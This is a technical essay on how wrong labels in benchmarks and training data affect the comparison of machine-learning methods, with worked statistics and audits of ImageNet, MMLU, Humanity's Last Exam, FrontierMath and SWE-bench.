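Label errors are concentrated on cases where the methods disagree because cases that are hard for annotators are often hard for methods too. A technician may hesitate over a blurred cell with a faint dot in it, and A and B may well classify that cell differently. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, argue that such cases produce much of the noise in human labels, which researchers had usually attributed to random lapses of attention. In their model, every case is either easy or hard. All annotators agree on the easy cases, but each annotator labels a hard case by flipping a coin, which may be weighted differently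 for each person. Two annotators will therefore sometimes agree on a hard case by chance. They mention a dataset in which about 15% of the agreed labels were probably on hard cases, and they expect a second annotator to expose only about half of the hard cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) develops a more detailed model of the same kind, with separate terms for the case, the annotator and the circumstances of the labelling.

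This model can easily produce the values in the middle rows of the table. If 4% of the cells are hard and the technician labels them by flipping a fair coin, 2% of all labels will be wrong. If half of the hard cells are also disagreement cases, ε_D is 20%.

ImageNet provides good evidence for this overlap. It is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and its 50,000 validation images usually serve as a test set. Trained annotators relabelled all of these images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Measured against the new labels, a leading classifier called EVA-02 is correct on 96.9% of the single-object images whose old label was right, but on only 35.6% of those whose old label was wrong. The wrongly labelled images make up 9% of the single-object images but account for about two thirds of EVA-02's mistakes on single-object images. For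 GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the two accuracies are 80.9% and 46.1%, and the wrongly labelled images account for about a fifth of its mistakes. Every disagreement case is a mistake by one of the two methods, so ε_D for a pair of strong classifiers could be several times ε.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares the answer key for 1,065 test questions with an independent labeller's answers, which differed on 37. The model under test was marked wrong on 39.9% of those 37 questions and on 12.2% of the rest. Some of the extra failures may be errors in the key, because the model was graded against it. Even so, only 11% of the model's mistakes were on the disputed questions.

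### When errors favour the worse method

Wrong labels may also fall more often on one method's wins than on the other's. Let b be the share of cases that only the better method gets right, and c the share that only the worse method gets right, so that δ = b − c. Let q_b be the share of correct labels on the better method's wins, and q_w the share on the worse method's wins. The better method keeps q_b × b of its wins and gains (1 − q_w) × c from wrong labels. The worse method keeps q_w × c and gains (1 − q_b) × b. Subtracting one total from the other gives an average measured gap of

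(2q_b − 1)b − (2q_w − 1)c

Dorner and Hardt derive an equivalent expression, which is negative when (2q_w − 1)c is larger than (2q_b − 1)b. The worse method then comes out ahead.

Suppose B alone is right on 3% of cells, mainly those with very young parasites, which technicians often overlook, and A alone is right on 2%, mainly clear cells. If 70% of the labels are correct in the first group and 95% in the second, B's measured lead averages 0.4 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.6 points, although its true lead is 1 point. Collecting more cells raises the chance that a paired test wrongly finds A significantly better, from about 39% with 3,900 cells to 80% with 10,900 and above 99.9% with 40,000.

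In this example, 1% of all cells are disagreement cases with a wrong label, so ε_D is 20%. The same ε_D can produce very different results, depending on which cells B does better on. In every row of the next table, ε_D is 20% and the true gap is 1 point. In the first and third rows, each label on a hard cell has a 50% chance of being right, and all other labels are right.

| Where the errors fall | q_b | q_w | Average measured gap |
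|---|---|---|---|
| On hard cells, where both classifiers only guess | 0.83 | 0.75 | +1.0 |
| Equally often on both classifiers' wins | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.6 |
| On hard cells, which account for B's whole lead | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Mostly on B's wins | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.6 |

If both classifiers only guess on the hard cells, they win about equally many of them, so B's lead comes entirely from easy cells and the bad labels don't shrink it. If B's lead comes entirely from hard cells, coin-toss labels hide all of it. The ranking can reverse even with unbiased annotators. If A is better on easy cells and B is better by a wider margin on hard ones, coin-toss labels on the hard cells can leave only A's advantage visible.

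Unequal label error rates can also make two equally accurate methods appear to differ. If A and B each win 2.5% of cells, and labels are right on 90% of B's wins but only 80% of A's, B will appear to lead by half a percentage point on average. With 15,700 cells, this false lead will be significant on McNemar's test about 80% of the time. If label errors were equally common on both methods' wins, the false positive rate would be 5%.

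When a task has two possible answers, a wrong label on a case that only B, the better method, gets right causes B to be scored wrong and A right. This cuts B's measured lead by two cases. The order can therefore reverse when such errors exceed half the true gap, which is only 0.5% of all test cases for a gap of 1 percentage point. If the overall label error rate is below half the true gap, B stays ahead on average wherever the errors fall. In a task with many possible answers, a wrong label usually causes both methods to be scored wrong, so a reversal takes about twice as many errors.

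In their theorem on how many votes to buy per case, Dorner and Hardt assume that q_b is at least as high as q_w, which rules out a reversal as long as labels are right more often than not. They justify this with an example in which the better method fails only on the hardest tenth of cases and the worse method guesses at random. All of the worse method's wins are then among the hardest cases, where annotators make more mistakes, so q_w is low. This argument is convincing when one method is much stronger than the other, but weaker when two methods of similar accuracy are good at different things or when a method beats the annotators on the cases they find hardest. Dorner and Hardt also point out that the assumption can fail if the worse method trained on part of the test set.

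### The 2021 study of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, brought wide attention to wrong test labels. They studied ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. For each case, they estimated how likely each possible label was, using a model that had not been trained on that case's label. They used these estimates to work out how often cases of one class carried the label of another, and to flag the cases whose recorded label looked least plausible.

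They then showed each flagged case to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers said whether they saw the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five supported the recorded label, Northcutt and colleagues counted it as an error. For two very large datasets, they had workers check only a sample of the flagged cases. The workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged errors. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for the sketches of QuickDraw. These are lower bounds, because the method misses errors in cases it doesn't flag.

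The study is best known for finding that smaller models overtook larger ones when mislabelled images made up more of the test set and the models were scored on corrected labels. On ImageNet, the small classifier ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after a rise of 5 points. Northcutt and colleagues raised the share by keeping the mislabelled images for which the workers had agreed on a new label and randomly removing correctly labelled ones. They did not add any wrong labels, so the results do not show that a few more would have reversed the published rankings. On the original labels, the larger models generally stayed ahead.

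In ImageNet, 1,428 images, or 2.9% of those kept, had a clear correction. Raising that share to 9%, where ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50, required removing about 70% of the correctly labelled images. In CIFAR-10, only 18 images had a clear correction, so the reversal there depends on how the models classify those 18. The 5-point rise that produces it requires removing about 97% of the other images. On the actual test sets, correcting or removing the errors left the rankings of 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models largely unchanged. The experiment shows that a small model can be the better choice for data with many more images of the kind that annotators mislabel, and that testing with the original labels would not reveal this.

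On the mislabelled images alone, the large model NASNet ranked first of the 34 models by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 went from last to first. The way the researchers found the errors may have exaggerated the change. They used a ResNet-50 to flag errors in ImageNet and a VGG model for CIFAR-10, and counted an image as correctable only if the workers accepted the label the flagging model suggested. For ImageNet, this selects images on which a ResNet-50 avoided the annotators' mistake and leaves out those on which it repeated the mistake but NASNet did not. This selection is less likely to explain why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50, since it should have helped ResNet-50 at least as much.

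### Methods that learn the annotators' errors

A method can gain points by repeating the annotators' mistakes. Suppose the technician who labelled the test cells also labelled A's training cells, and regularly mistook specks of stain for parasites. A learns to call these specks parasites and gets a point each time the technician made that mistake in the test set. B learns from labels confirmed by a DNA test, so it calls the cells healthy and loses the point. These cells are really wins for B, but all their labels are wrong, so they lower q_b without affecting q_w.

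Testing A on new cells will not reveal the problem if the same technician labels them. Northcutt and colleagues stress that the model has correctly learned a pattern in the labels and has not seen the test images before, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. A model can learn only systematic errors this way, because nothing in a cell's image predicts a random slip. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that people's labelling errors depend on the text they are labelling, so models may learn them. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov describe earlier work in which a model learned one annotator's biases and then did badly on test data labelled by someone else.

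Unreliable labels on hard training cases can also make a method get easy cases wrong. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov consider a method that separates two classes with a flat boundary, chosen to make as few mistakes as possible on the training cases. Suppose a band of hard cases lies near the correct boundary, with a few easy cases between the band and the boundary. If the hard cases are labelled by coin toss and most happen to get the other class's label, the boundary moves to the far side of the band, leaving the easy cases on the wrong side. Such a chance imbalance grows only with the square root of the number of cases, so the damage shrinks in larger training sets. With 10,000 training cases, 15% of them hard, they could not rule out mistakes on about 1% of easy cases. For the voted perceptron, a learning algorithm then common in language processing, a simplified analysis suggested that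 the damage may not shrink however large the training set is.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence than the 2021 study that models learn ImageNet's errors. Annotators relabelled every image in 625 ImageNet classes, so no model decided which labels to check, though the annotators saw model predictions as they worked. Of the 13 models ranked, EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, came first overall but 12th on single-object images whose old label was wrong. InternVL3.5, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, came 11th overall and first on those images.

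Switching to the new labels raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 6.0 points and lowered EVA-02's by 0.1, which cut EVA-02's lead from 13.7 points to 7.7. Wrong labels explain only part of that change. The new scoring accepts any object in an image that belongs to one of the classes, while the old scoring accepted only one, and a model trained on ImageNet may have learned which object the old labels usually name.

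In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested 103 classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. For the images taken from ImageNet, Guo counted an answer as correct only if new annotators had found that class in the image. Under this stricter scoring, the best model lost 13% of its original successes, because it had received credit for naming objects that weren't there.

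*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) proposes a simple check for models that have memorised a public answer key. Such a model should lose accuracy on the cases whose labels have been corrected, because it will keep giving the old answers. The check detects only exact repetition of stored labels, and a model that has never seen the key may also lose accuracy on these cases if it has learned the annotators' general habits.

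### Rankings on corrected labels

Rankings often change little when researchers correct the labels. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard had no correct answer in the key, yet strict scoring moved the ten best models by at most two places. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical rankings, was 0.93, so about 3.5% of model pairs changed order. In *KnowVis* (2026), a test of image generators, researchers corrected an automatic judge's mistakes on 50 images from five models, and no model moved by more than one place. A sample that small could easily miss a change between models with similar scores.

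One reason for this stability is that many wrong labels lower every model's score equally. Guo found that, of the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong according to the old labels, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. These errors can't change the gap between any two of the 66 models. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests how well models predict the growth of a program's running time, simulates this effect. With 15% of the labels randomly corrupted, the gap between two models varied by about 0.57 points if both were scored against the same wrong labels, and by 1.52 points if each was scored against its own. The paper concludes that the label error rate overstates the risk to rankings, which is right for random errors. It also argues that a systematic bias in the labels is the same for every model, but this is less reassuring, because the same wrong label can raise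 one model's score and lower another's.

The other reason is that most pairs in a long ranking are too far apart for label errors to reverse them. Kisel and colleagues tested 13 models, and 5 of the 78 pairs changed order, all of them pairs that were within 2 points under the old labels. In all five, a model that relied on ImageNet's training labels lost its lead to one of the SigLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. A high overall rank correlation can therefore hide reversals in the comparisons that matter most to someone choosing between two leading models.

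The full relabelling of ImageNet also contains one of these reversals. Volkov and colleagues found that EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet's labels, led the largest SigLIP 2 model by 87.07% to 86.74% on the old labels but trailed it by 88.23% to 88.99% on the new ones. The standard error of each gap is about 0.15 points by Wang's rule of thumb, so both leads would pass a significance test. More generous scoring of images with several objects may explain part of the change, but the SigLIP 2 model also leads on single-object images, by 89.7% to 88.8%.

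Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, found a clearer example in a task with two answers. They checked the labels of POPE, a benchmark in which models say whether a given object appears in a photograph, and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong, compared with 1.7% of the "no" labels. Such errors favour a model that says yes too readily. On the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B beat Ovis2-4B by 94.7% to 92.3% on the 3,000 questions of the version with randomly chosen absent objects. McNemar's statistic for this difference is at least 13.4, the value if the two models never made a mistake on the same question, and significance needs only 3.84. On the corrected labels, Ovis2-4B led by 96.6% to 95.7%. The number of absent objects reported as present rose from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B and from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B. Neuhaus and Hein also removed questions whose answer was unclear,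 including 13.8% of those labelled "yes", so corrected labels account for only part of the reversal.

The largest changes in ranking come from BIRD, a benchmark that tests AI agents that turn questions into database queries. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, randomly sampled 100 of its questions, corrected 48 and tested 16 agents on both versions. The agents moved by five places on average and by as many as nine. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and rose from seventh place to a tie for first. The rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.32.

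A sample of 100 can't separate agents a few points apart, but sampling alone doesn't explain the reshuffle, because the agents' order on the uncorrected sample closely matched their order on the full benchmark, with a correlation of 0.85. Besides correcting the answer key, Jin and colleagues rewrote 19 questions, edited the background information for 17 and altered the database for six, so the corrected sample was partly a different test. In some cases they could trace a lost point to a wrong answer in the key. On two questions, the agent SFT CodeS-15B had counted duplicate records that it should have left out. The annotators had made the same mistake, so the agent received credit for both answers until Jin and colleagues corrected the key.

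## How many wrong labels current benchmarks contain

In 2025 and 2026, auditors found flaws in from about 2% to more than 40% of the cases in well-known benchmarks. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) lists ambiguous questions and grading faults as well as wrong answer keys. In one grading fault, a program marks "4.00" wrong because the key has "4". A case is a broken item if its flaw makes the verdict uninformative, for instance because the grader rejects correct answers. Auditors usually count broken items and wrong labels together. Their totals, like any overall error rate, don't show how many extra cases are needed to compare two methods.

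### Older tests with short answers

On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted a study of the multiple-choice test MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle whether the key was right on 63 of these, using an earlier expert review called MMLU-Redux for 34 of them. The key was wrong on all 63, and the models' shared answer was right on 61. One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The key's answer was that both fall, while the models answered that only net exports fall.

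These errors lower each model's score by about 1.1 points without changing the gap between any two of the twelve models. A search for unanimous answers can't find errors on questions where the models split. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them, or 40%. If the search catches the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 it found imply about 158 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number is probably higher, since errors that human experts noticed are likely to be easier for models to detect too.

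Agreement among models is good evidence of a wrong key, but it isn't proof. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applies a similar search to MMStar, a set of questions about images, using three models. On 134 of the 1,500 questions, every readable answer was the same and differed from the key. The paper treats these as candidates for review, because models make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% or 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

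In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested a range of leading models on samples from fifteen older benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, aiming for what they call "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score is possible. Excluding one image benchmark, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the key for only 26. A typical faulty question, from the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, describes ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in another.

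On many of these tests, most of the mistakes that models appeared to make came from flaws in the test. On 300 questions from SVAMP, another set of simple arithmetic problems, the average model made 18.8 apparent mistakes before the cleaning and 4.3 after it. On GSM8K the number fell from 10.1 to 5.2. But flaws accounted for only 5% of mistakes on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions and 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to, so a developer who sees a model stuck at 95% can't assume that the last 5% is label noise. Auditors make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their review with MMLU-Redux on 100 questions that both had checked and found one disagreement, where an MMLU-Redux reviewer had replaced a correct key with a wrong one.

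### Expert-level questions

Harder tests have more errors, partly because of how their makers choose the questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions, most of which need graduate-level knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer. A model will usually fail a question that has a wrong answer key, so this filter removes many sound questions and lets most of the faulty ones through. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed the filter, wrong keys would make up 16% of the 13,000.

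Human experts then reviewed the questions, but they spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading after comparing them with published literature. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a wrong or physically impossible answer for 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions.

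In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final expert decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The number of revisions overstates the errors that affect scoring, because many changed only the worked solution, which graders don't use. Most models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, and by 8 to 12 points on the full text-only exam. Dividing the second rise by the first implies that these questions make up about a quarter of the text-only exam.

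The corrections did not change the order of the seven models with published results on the full exam, apart from separating two that had tied. On the revised questions alone, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 19.0% to 14.4% before the corrections, but GPT-5.2 led by 52.5% to 48.9% afterwards. This reduced Gemini's lead on the full exam from 7.1 points to 4.9. Models helped check the answers and could suggest corrections, so some of the new answers may favour the way models interpret a question.

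FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, had even more errors, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch had finished the review, correcting 135 problems and removing 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. This share may be larger than the May figure because it includes less serious errors. Models scored higher on the corrected problems, and their ranking stayed similar. Many of the problems take a specialist hours or days to solve, so a reviewer can't easily check the answer key by solving each problem again.

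### Coding tasks with hidden tests

In many coding benchmarks, each task describes a bug or a missing feature in a real software project. An AI agent changes the code, and the benchmark grades the change with hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. The developers wrote those tests to check that particular fix, so a different but equally good fix may fail them.

OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified. Its later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covers 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular implementation details, in 26 they checked for features missing from the description, and the other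 seven had various faults. One task is to change pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a correct fix that doesn't use that name fails.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, and then audited that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code reviewed these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

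The share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks counted as flawed depends heavily on whether the auditor counts only tasks that are impossible to pass fairly or every task that could be better. *One to More, More to One* (2026) excludes only tasks with published evidence of a specific flaw, which removes 113 tasks, or 15%. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that AI agents had flagged, and the researchers tightened the grading of every task. They discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, together about two thirds of the benchmark.

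Flaws can also come from the agent's environment. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists examples from Terminal-Bench 2, including a task whose tests download files from the internet while they run, so a network failure could determine the verdict.

Removing flawed tasks changes some coding leaderboards, but this is weak evidence that the flaws favoured particular agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites an audit that found problems in over a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Removing those tasks raised the average score by 9.9% and shifted the rankings. The same paper reports that the two leading agents each solved 396 tasks and the next six were within 14 tasks (2.8 points) of them. Even if all 500 tasks were sound, a tester would need a gap of about 4 points to separate two agents whose results differed on 10% of tasks.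 Removing a random quarter of the tasks could easily reorder agents this close together.

### The loss of resolution

When no method can pass the broken cases, only the sound ones can separate two methods in a paired comparison. The table shows how this changes the smallest difference in accuracy on sound cases that each benchmark can detect with 80% power, assuming the two methods disagree on 10% of those cases.

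| Benchmark | Cases | Share with flaws | Detectable gap if all cases were sound | Detectable gap using only the sound cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (the 5,406 questions) | 5,406 | at least 2% | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | about 26% | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | about 30% | 3.3 points | 3.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | at least 16% | 4.0 points | 4.3 points |
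| FrontierMath before correction | 350 | 42% | 4.7 points | 6.2 points |

With 30% of its tasks broken, SWE-Bench Pro has about 512 sound tasks left, and the smallest detectable gap between two methods rises by only a fifth. If every method fails the broken tasks, deleting them raises the scores but doesn't make the comparison more sensitive. Repairing them does, because it adds sound tasks.

Broken tasks do more damage when agents pass them by luck. Suppose each of two agents passes a random half of the 219 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, for instance by happening to choose the function name the tests expect. The agents will then disagree on about 110 of these tasks, in addition to about 51 sound ones. The smallest detectable gap rises to 6.9 points, and deleting the broken tasks brings it back to 3.9. In many comparisons, though, the size of a small benchmark still matters more than its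 flaws. Even a flawless SWE-Bench Pro could not reliably separate two agents that were 2 points apart and disagreed on 10% of the tasks.

### Saturation

Broken items affect the scores of strong methods more, because they make up a larger share of the remaining failures. When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. If the best model failed all 82 flawed tasks, they would account for 86% of its failures, and no model could score above 83.6%. Only about 13 of the best model's failures would be on sound tasks. A new model that solved all 13 would be significantly better under McNemar's test only if it failed no more than about four of the tasks the best model solved. Scores would appear to level off even if models were still improving quickly.

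Strong models do not fail every flawed task, however. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. If a model with a score of 80.9% solved 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, the other 51 would make up just over half of its failures.

The figures for SWE-Bench Pro also rule out this assumption. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the model with that score failed 144 tasks. The agents counted 200 broken tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of them. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests barely check the requested feature. The agents gave this as the main problem for about 30 tasks and the engineers for about 69. Even if the best model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least about 26 tasks with other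 flaws by the agents' count, or about 36 by the engineers' count.

### Flaws that reward exposure to the test

A model can pass a test that requires an unstated detail if its training data included the task or its solution. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when tasks come from public software projects. One task in SWE-bench Verified requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. On this task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

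OpenAI looked for other signs of contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

Label errors from unstated requirements favour a model that has seen the project's own solutions. Suppose two models are equally good at writing correct fixes, but only one has seen the solutions. On a task with an unstated requirement, both write a working fix, but only the model that has seen the solution passes. If this happens on 31 of 500 tasks and the models split 50 other disagreements evenly, that model leads by 6.2 points. McNemar's statistic is then 11.9, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

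That example is close to a worst case. OpenAI shows that GPT-5.2 used outside knowledge on one task, but doesn't show that it did so on all 31. A capable agent can sometimes guess the expected name from the surrounding code. All three models that OpenAI questioned had also seen some of the material, and comparing two models cancels out any exposure they share. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, yet models still pass many of its broken tasks.

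Recognising a question may help much less when a model can work out the answer anyway. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) studied this with twelve models and four medical tests. For the three tests with distinctive answer options, they showed each model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models succeeded for about a quarter of the questions. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. But this link disappeared in comparisons of different models on the same question, so it probably arises because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. By contrast, skill alone may not be enough to pass a coding task that requires an unstated name.

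### What the audits miss

Auditors save time by looking mainly at cases that models fail or dispute, which affects what they find. OpenAI's engineers did not review the 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that o3 solved consistently. The 59.4% is therefore the share of flawed tasks among those that o3 often failed, and the 82 flawed tasks they found are a minimum for the whole benchmark. In SWE-Bench Pro, 445 tasks got no review beyond the automated filter. Vendrow and colleagues also describe their counts as a lower bound, because they could not find a faulty question if every model agreed with its answer key.

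The flaws this selection misses are mostly ones that give models undeserved credit. A test that accepts incomplete fixes goes unreviewed if every model passes it, as does a wrong answer key that every model matches. Correcting only the failures can raise a model's score but never lower it, so the increases reported after an audit may be too large. Guo's stricter scoring of ImageNet-Hard shows that undeserved credit can be common. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro cited weak tests more than twice as often as the AI agents did, so automated review may be particularly poor at finding this kind of flaw.

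Few auditors report the error rate on disagreement cases, but Nananukul and Kejriwal do. They had a language model check the answer keys for three groups of questions from the medical tests, followed by a second review of each flagged question. The table shows the flags that remained.

| Group of questions | Questions checked | Wrong or outdated key | Another answer also defensible | Ambiguous question | Share flagged |
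|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 6 | 15 | 39 | 13% |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 61% |
| All twelve models right (sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The flaws are most concentrated among questions that every model got wrong, and most of the flaws there can't affect a comparison. Among the questions the leading models disagreed on, only 1.3% had a wrong or outdated answer key. At that rate, the noise multiplier for a four-option test is about 1.03. If all 60 flagged questions in this group had wrong labels, the rate would be 13.5% and the multiplier about 1.35. Allowing for the flagged questions raised the models' scores by 2 to 3 points and left their order almost unchanged.

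These multipliers assume that flaws are equally common among both models' wins. The auditor was also a language model, so it may have misread some questions in the same way as the models it was checking. Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the flagged questions for doctors to review, but the doctors can't find wrong keys that the auditor accepted, because those questions weren't flagged.

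## Mislabelled training cases

Wrong training labels change what the methods learn, so they can alter the true gap between them. A tester with perfect test labels can measure the altered gap, but can't tell how the methods would compare after training on clean data. The comparison on clean data may not matter, though. Cormack and Kołcz argue that developers should train spam filters on the labels that ordinary users supply, errors included, and keep more careful labels for scoring.

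### Slower learning

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many training examples are enough when some of the labels are wrong. Their learner chooses from a fixed list of N rules, one of which is always right. Each training label is wrong with probability η, whatever the example and whatever happened to the other labels. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. With probability at least 1 − f, that rule's error rate on new cases is below t if the number of training examples is at least

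m = 2 × ln(2N/f) / (t²(1 − 2η)²)

Here t is the accepted error rate, f is the accepted probability of exceeding it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The training label error rate η must be below one half. If η is unknown, an upper limit on it can be used instead.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the full proof. It uses the same algebra as noisy test labels, because the training set is in effect a noisy benchmark on which the learner compares N candidate rules. The right rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, and a rule with error rate t disagrees with a further share t(1 − 2η). Noise therefore shrinks the difference between the two rules by a factor of 1 − 2η, and the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples to detect it.

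Angluin and Laird's running example is a customs official who learns to spot smugglers and wants to be 98% sure of being right about at least 80% of travellers. If the official chooses among 1,000 rules, the formula gives a training sample of 576 travellers when every label is correct, 900 when 10% of labels are wrong, 1,600 when 20% are wrong and 14,400 when 40% are wrong.

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but far fewer may be enough. With perfect labels, the official could keep any rule that has made no mistakes so far, and 54 travellers would be enough. Angluin and Laird also mention a tighter bound, which Laird calculated in 1987, that grows with 1/t instead of 1/t². *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) uses a bound of this kind, which still contains the factor 1/(1 − 2η)².

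The bound is almost no help in estimating how many examples a modern neural network needs. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* studies Laya, a language model with about 395 million parameters that picks one of several listed answers to a question about a message. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, Laya can represent about 2^(6.3 billion) rules, and the bound for a 13% error rate is therefore more than 500 billion examples. Laya reached that error rate with 2,818 examples, partly because it had already learned from other text.

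Two of the assumptions also fail for networks. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be computationally intractable even for very simple rules, and network training doesn't do this search. Real errors also depend on the example. Suppose every case is truly positive, 10% of cases are mislabelled 60% of the time, and the rest are mislabelled 48% of the time. Angluin and Laird calculate that the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that gets the first group wrong disagrees with only 47.2%. More training data makes the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule, although fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

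The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is still a rough guide to how many more training cases are needed when some are mislabelled. The Laya study replaced some of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong options and left the test labels alone. With 10% replaced, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss, though the data don't exclude a loss of up to 1.7 points. With 20% replaced, the 2,818 rows were as useful as about 1,100 clean ones, a factor of 2.6 where the formula gives 2.8. With 40% replaced, they were as useful as about 450, a factor of 6 where the formula gives 25. Some of Laya's questions have as many as twelve options, so random errors are spread across the wrong options and the right one remains the most common. The close match at 20% is therefore partly luck, and each figure for noisy labels comes from a single training run.

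### Gaps that grow, shrink and reverse

A bound for one learner doesn't show how the difference between two learners changes. The Laya study also trained a much simpler classifier on the same rows, using counts of words and short strings of characters. The table gives the accuracy of both on 1,065 test questions. The "confusable" errors replace the right answer with the wrong option Laya is most likely to confuse it with.

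| Wrong training labels | Laya | Word-count classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% | 0.9 |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.8% | 3.9 |
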